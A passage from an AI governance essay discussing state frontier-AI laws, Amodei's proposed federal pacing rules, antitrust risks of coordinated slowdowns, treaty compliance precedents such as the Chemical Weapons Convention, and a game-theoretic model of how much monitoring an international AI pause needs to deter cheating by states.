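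| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than a day. The laws may have more effect by creating a public record that journalists, investors and courts can use. They do not limit how capable a model may become.

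The revenue threshold could miss some of the companies most likely to neglect safety. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales can buy a great deal of compute and has strong reasons to hurry. California puts some lighter duties on smaller companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't require them to publish a full safety framework. The EU instead presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations needs the strictest treatment, however little its maker earns.

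Compute is a better guide to danger than revenue, but a compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If only the most capable system is dangerous, exempting a small company behind the leaders is harmless until it has nearly caught up. If any reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, the law should apply as soon as a model shows dangerous abilities in tests, whatever the company's size. Lawfare reports that some start-ups dispute whether the revenue threshold really spares them the burden of compliance.

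### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law that would go much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describe its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
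- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or testers it licenses, checks models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
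- **Pacing.** An agency holds back models that reach a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

The last principle is closest to Gan's common rule, though it limits what a company may build rather than how much research it does. In September Amodei also considered capping the compute that companies use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a company can pass them by making its model safer. That gives developers a reason to do safety work, but only if the tests can show whether a model is safe.

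Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough. The political prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill still needs the signature of a president who has rejected a slowdown. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

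### The price of going first

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It won't use a new frontier model for research on its successors until 14 days after training. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

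The 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The gap is consistent with a company being able to accept more restraint when its rivals have to match it.

Constantin quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. In Gan's model the loss would be modest, because each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by only about 1.08. If three companies were level and one finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. But Gan chose the model's sensitivity to head starts to fit an assumed racing speed, and a real delay could do more damage if customers signed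 long contracts with rivals in the meantime.

Amodei thinks going first also brings rewards, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, but one morning's price is weak evidence, especially since the shares had dipped below their issue price the week before.

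OpenAI's response to Anthropic shows that a company may follow another's example, though not fully. After Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but finds that they provide less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI also disclosed, on the day Amodei published his second essay, that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

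So Anthropic's example probably moved OpenAI part of the way, but OpenAI had already said that it favoured pacing. An example is less likely to move a company that thinks the danger is small. In Gan's model, even a near-total halt by one of three companies achieves only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

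### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

The charge that safety rules protect established companies is strongest when complying costs every company the same amount. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting companies below a certain size reduces this problem but makes it easier for a dangerous small company to avoid scrutiny. A graduated rule would be better, with cheap tests for every company and expensive audits only for models that score high enough on those tests to cause alarm.

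The charge is weaker against a limit on capability, because the leading companies reach the limit first. But a newcomer would later need permission from an agency that had learned its job by supervising those companies, and the tests might suit their methods better than the newcomer's. That is a good reason not to let companies write the tests, whatever Amodei's motives.

In Gan's model, a market with fewer companies is safer because each extra rival makes every company race harder. The risk is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. If the model is right, a rule that kept newcomers out would reduce the risk a little, and the leaders could sincerely recommend it even though it would also make them richer. A rule on speed that covered every company would reduce the risk much more, without keeping newcomers out.

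### Rivals who slow down together may break the law

Competition law normally assumes that the public gains when companies compete harder. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which may include an agreement among rivals to release worse products or to release the same products later. Anthropic can delay its own training without making any such agreement, but it takes a greater legal risk if it agrees with OpenAI that both will delay.

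Good intentions are not a complete defence. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Agreements about technology can be illegal too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and in 2021 the EU fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaner exhaust systems. AI developers would be delaying a hazard rather than suppressing a safeguard as the carmakers did, but they would have to persuade a court of the difference.

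Punishing a holdout is also legally risky. If the leading developers and Nvidia agreed to deny chips to a company that refused audits, the company could sue them for an illegal boycott. King and Lenox mention competition law as one reason the chemical association had so little power to penalise its members. The industry may therefore be unable to use its strongest sanction against an outsider unless a government authorises it.

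The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone, because publicly agreeing with a rival is not the same as making a deal with it. Conditional promises are legally riskier. "We will slow down if you do" is a natural thing to say to a rival in a trust dilemma, but a regulator could read it as an invitation to collude.

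Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow companies to talk about safety, but has not received one. Altman said that safety work need not wait for it. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but should not discuss prices or customers. Guidance would be less useful for an agreement on release dates or research spending, because such an agreement is meant to limit competition.

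The Accord's regular meetings to set standards fall somewhere in between. Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns, although the commitments are about safety controls rather than speed. American law treats some joint work on standards leniently by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

Legislation avoids most of these problems. Companies may generally lobby for a law together even if it would restrict competition, and once a statute sets the limit, obeying it is not a conspiracy. The holdout must obey it too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. Congress could bind every developer in the United States, but a Chinese company that did no business there would still be free to race.

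## How long can an agreement wait for late or secret non-compliance?

After a state or company accepts limits, the others have to decide how long to tolerate delay in complying. Treaty members have often been very patient with members that complied late, and with some that never complied. Whether an AI agreement could be as patient depends on what a late or cheating member can do in the meantime.

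### Unable, unclear or unwilling?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They think three other causes are more common:

- **Unclear rules.** GATT prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers limit their American sales "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that was a breach.
- **Lack of capacity.** Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC use. Most of the rest were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without help.
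- **Time.** Changing an industry takes years, so a snapshot can make a member look worse than it is.

To remedy non-compliance, they favour money and technical help, better ways of settling disputes, and enough openness that a government has to explain itself. They would reserve coercion for egregious cases. They also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

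Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, so their belief that states tend to comply is a working assumption. It is unclear, for example, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Incapacity also doesn't explain some cases of non-compliance. Several European countries missed their limits under a 1999 protocol on air pollution, although its wording was clear and they had enough time. The more capable governments did no better than the others.

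The enforcement school, represented earlier by Downs and colleagues, replies that compliance is good mostly because treaties are undemanding, and that more demanding ones need penalties. Both sides cite the example of oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect.

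Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the authorities could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Ports could use the threat of detention only because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and inspections mattered because they could lead to detention. An AI agreement would likewise work better with rules about things inspectors can count, such as chips, than with rules about what researchers may try.

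### Late Americans, late Russians and hidden Syrian bombs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave members ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks, and both missed the final date. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 60%. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, which was also the last declared munition anywhere, on 7 July 2023. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, confirmed this the same day (OPCW, 2023).

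Over Iran's objection, the other members asked the two countries for new completion dates, regular reports and visits to the plants, although they could have declared a breach instead. The Americans finished 11 years after the last date in the treaty. *Statement by the High Representative on the complete destruction of chemical weapons* (2023), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), welcomes the news and describes the work as complete before the scheduled date in September.

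This appears to support Chayes and Chayes. Russia was short of money, and other countries helped pay for its destruction plants. The United States had the money, but people living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky opposed incinerators, and developing another method took years. Neither government seems to have been trying to keep a usable arsenal.

But the enforcement school can explain this case too. In 1985, long before the treaty, Congress had ordered most of the American stock destroyed, and HDIAC, a Pentagon information centre, calls the stockpile obsolete. A government has little reason to cheat over weapons it already wants to get rid of. The delay was also fairly harmless, because inspectors knew where the weapons were and neither country could gain an advantage by being slow.

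Syria is a much better test of how to handle deliberate cheating. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which members removed and destroyed. Inspectors soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

The convention has strong inspection powers on paper. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that any member can request a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, which the suspected state can't refuse. No member requested one in Syria. Russia protected the Syrian government at the UN Security Council, and the heaviest penalty under the convention itself came in 2021, when Syria lost its vote and some other rights. American missile strikes punished particular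 attacks but did not uncover the hidden stocks.

The truth emerged only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors working with the new authorities found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that at least 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed by September, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, says that in November the head of the inspectorate praised Syria's cooperation.

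Help and patience worked for members that wanted to comply but did little with one that didn't. Mild penalties didn't work either, and it is hard to say whether heavier ones would have, because Russia blocked them. The case does show that a determined government hid weapons from a respected inspectorate for about 11 years, and that the convention survived because those weapons could not threaten most of its members.

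### Detecting a breach in time to matter

In the late 1970s, American arms negotiators considered verification adequate if it would reveal significant cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively. That time can be long. A treaty on missile defences allowed certain large radars only on the edge of the country, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The two governments argued about it for years, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

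Chayes and Chayes treat this as a success for persuasion, but they also note that the Soviet Union had earlier put radars up to 400 kilometres inside its borders. Some observers thought that the lack of an American reaction encouraged it to go further at Krasnoyarsk. Even so, one misplaced radar did not threaten the strategic balance, so the United States could safely spend several years arguing about it.

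For AI, the available time depends on how quickly a cheating follower could reach a paused leader. *Agreements Have a Clock*, whose payoffs appeared earlier in the comparison of leaders and followers, works this out from two sources of progress. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Copying from the leader closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it brings in less and less as the follower gets closer. If G is the gap, r is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and c is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, then:

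catch-up time = (1 ÷ c) × ln(1 + c × G ÷ r)

Suppose the follower is six months behind and had been keeping pace with the leader, at one month's worth of progress per month. Its own research contributed 0.2 months of that and copying contributed 0.8, so c is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 13%. Once the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its old speed. Six months after the halt, it is still 1.9 months behind and moving at less than half its old speed.

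In Li Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI models improve. The 12 months is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. A real follower that copied less would arrive sooner.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause, even if everybody complies, because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research could go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Replacing 0.2 in the formula with 0.4 and 0.8 gives catch-up times of 8.2 months after one year and 5.2 months after two. The full model gives 8.6 and 5.7. An inspector who compared only the two countries' best models would not notice the change.

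A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can therefore become useless. If the agreement gives inspectors a year to find a breach, they meet the deadline by catching a follower after ten months. But a follower that began cheating one year into the pause would have overtaken the leader more than a month before it was caught.

### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Monitoring must make countries expect to lose more than they gain by cheating, and it must burden each country less than the agreement benefits it.

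In Gan's main example, the two countries would share control equally. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 in an open race and 3.2 from a successful breakout. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time and an open race follows, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. A 32% chance of catching it within 12 months takes much less monitoring than the same chance within six.

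Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Gan assumes a price at which the costs rise as follows:

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
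| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

The date moves a good deal when the conditions change:

| Change to the example | Agreement holds until month |
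|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

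Matched safety research helps because, in the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs, which makes the agreement worth more and cheating less attractive. With half-price monitoring, the agreement lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

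The last row is the most worrying for the long run. A follower six months behind, with as many chips as the leader and relying on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to begin with monitoring at the original price. At half the price, an agreement could begin, but by the model's formula it would last only about five months. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so a pause would be easier to hold now than after China had caught up in hardware.

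Monitoring that deters a breach also won't necessarily stop one. At the 32% level, a rational government in the model doesn't cheat, but one that misjudged the odds and tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's price.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

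Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, and other reasonable choices change the result drastically. The payoffs assume that an open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the figure is 80% in the scenario behind the rest of the model. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so the threat of a race doesn't deter cheating. That threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

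The model has only two countries, and its inspectors never raise a false alarm. It also assumes that passing the paused leader is decisive, but in Gan's simulation, described earlier, the follower overtakes the leader and still finishes second. If a temporary lead is worth little, the other countries have longer to respond than the table suggests. Repeated renewals, which the model leaves out, could also discourage cheating, since a country that cheats would lose the benefits of later rounds.

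The time available to respond to a breach will shrink as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing while the leader stands still. This trend is much more certain than the dates.

### Leaving in the open

Better inspection helps detect secret violations, but it can make a sudden, open break easier. If two countries trust the inspectors, each can let the other keep large data centres running for permitted work. A government could then expel the inspectors and begin a forbidden training run the next day, because its chips would still be in place. Without that trust, the countries might have insisted on dismantling the chips, and a defector would have needed months or years to rebuild.

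If a country breaks the agreement openly, its rival at least knows at once. In Gan's model, a leader that can restart immediately loses nothing when a follower openly breaks the agreement. But a country that needs two months to reassemble its researchers and reload its clusters loses two months, which matters most when the two sides are nearly level.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses adding a second processor to each AI chip, sealed against tampering, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done. An agreement could rely on this verification alone, or it could also have the processor enforce rules by making the chip refuse forbidden work. With enforcement, a government that left the agreement would still have its chips, but it would have to break into them or find others before it could do the forbidden work.

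Chip security protects better against a large forbidden training run than against the theft of a powerful model, because the training run would require breaking into a great many chips and the theft might require only one. Inspections for sabotage can also miss compromised chips. If inspectors take apart one finished chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

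Neither side is likely to trust a lock the other designed. One proposal is to put two processors in each chip, one from each bloc, and shut the chip down if their outputs disagree. That might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which is affordable. The harder problem is political, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc switch off the other's chips. Millions of chips already in use lack such processors, so for some years an agreement would have to rely mostly on inspection.

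### Grace periods, reviews and responses

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years. An AI agreement could give a state with almost no chips just as long, but the extra time should depend on how far a state is from a dangerous system, not on how rich it is. For a close follower, the agreement can wait for the catch-up time minus the time needed to confirm a breach and respond. If inspectors need three months to confirm a breach and the leader needs two months to restart, Gan's figures leave seven months at the start of the pause, 3.6 months after a year and about three weeks after two years.

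How long an agreement can wait also depends on what is late. A company whose safety report is three months overdue can be given help and a new deadline, provided that inspectors can see its data centres. A state's delay in declaring its chips is more serious, because inspectors would need that declaration to find a secret project. The United States and Russia could be years late in destroying their chemical weapons partly because everyone knew where the weapons were.

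Reviews should come before monitoring stops being worthwhile, so in Gan's main example a first review after 12 months would be sensible and one after 24 would be too late. Members would then need fresh estimates of the follower's catch-up time and a detection deadline that shortens as that time falls. Gan also suggests scheduling an earlier restart. This avoids the dangerous late period, but the race would resume with more compute, 16 times as much after two years at the model's growth rate. Slowing the growth in chips during the pause seems better, because that growth is what shortens the catch-up time.

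Some responses should be automatic, because a dispute that lasted years, as the one over Krasnoyarsk did, would outlast the agreement. But an automatic return to racing would be reckless. If false alarms had a 1% chance of triggering it each month, the agreement would have a 21% chance of ending by mistake within two years. The first automatic step should be one that members can undo, such as an inspection within days and a halt to all work at the suspected site. If the suspected member refuses, the others could be free to resume development up to a stated level without its consent, so that it cannot use a veto to delay the response.

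None of this will deter cheating unless the leader can also restart quickly. In Gan's example, each month saved in restarting adds about four months to the life of the agreement. But a country that keeps its teams and clusters ready to respond to a breach could also use them to break the agreement itself, so inspectors would have to watch those preparations as closely as they would watch the research itself.
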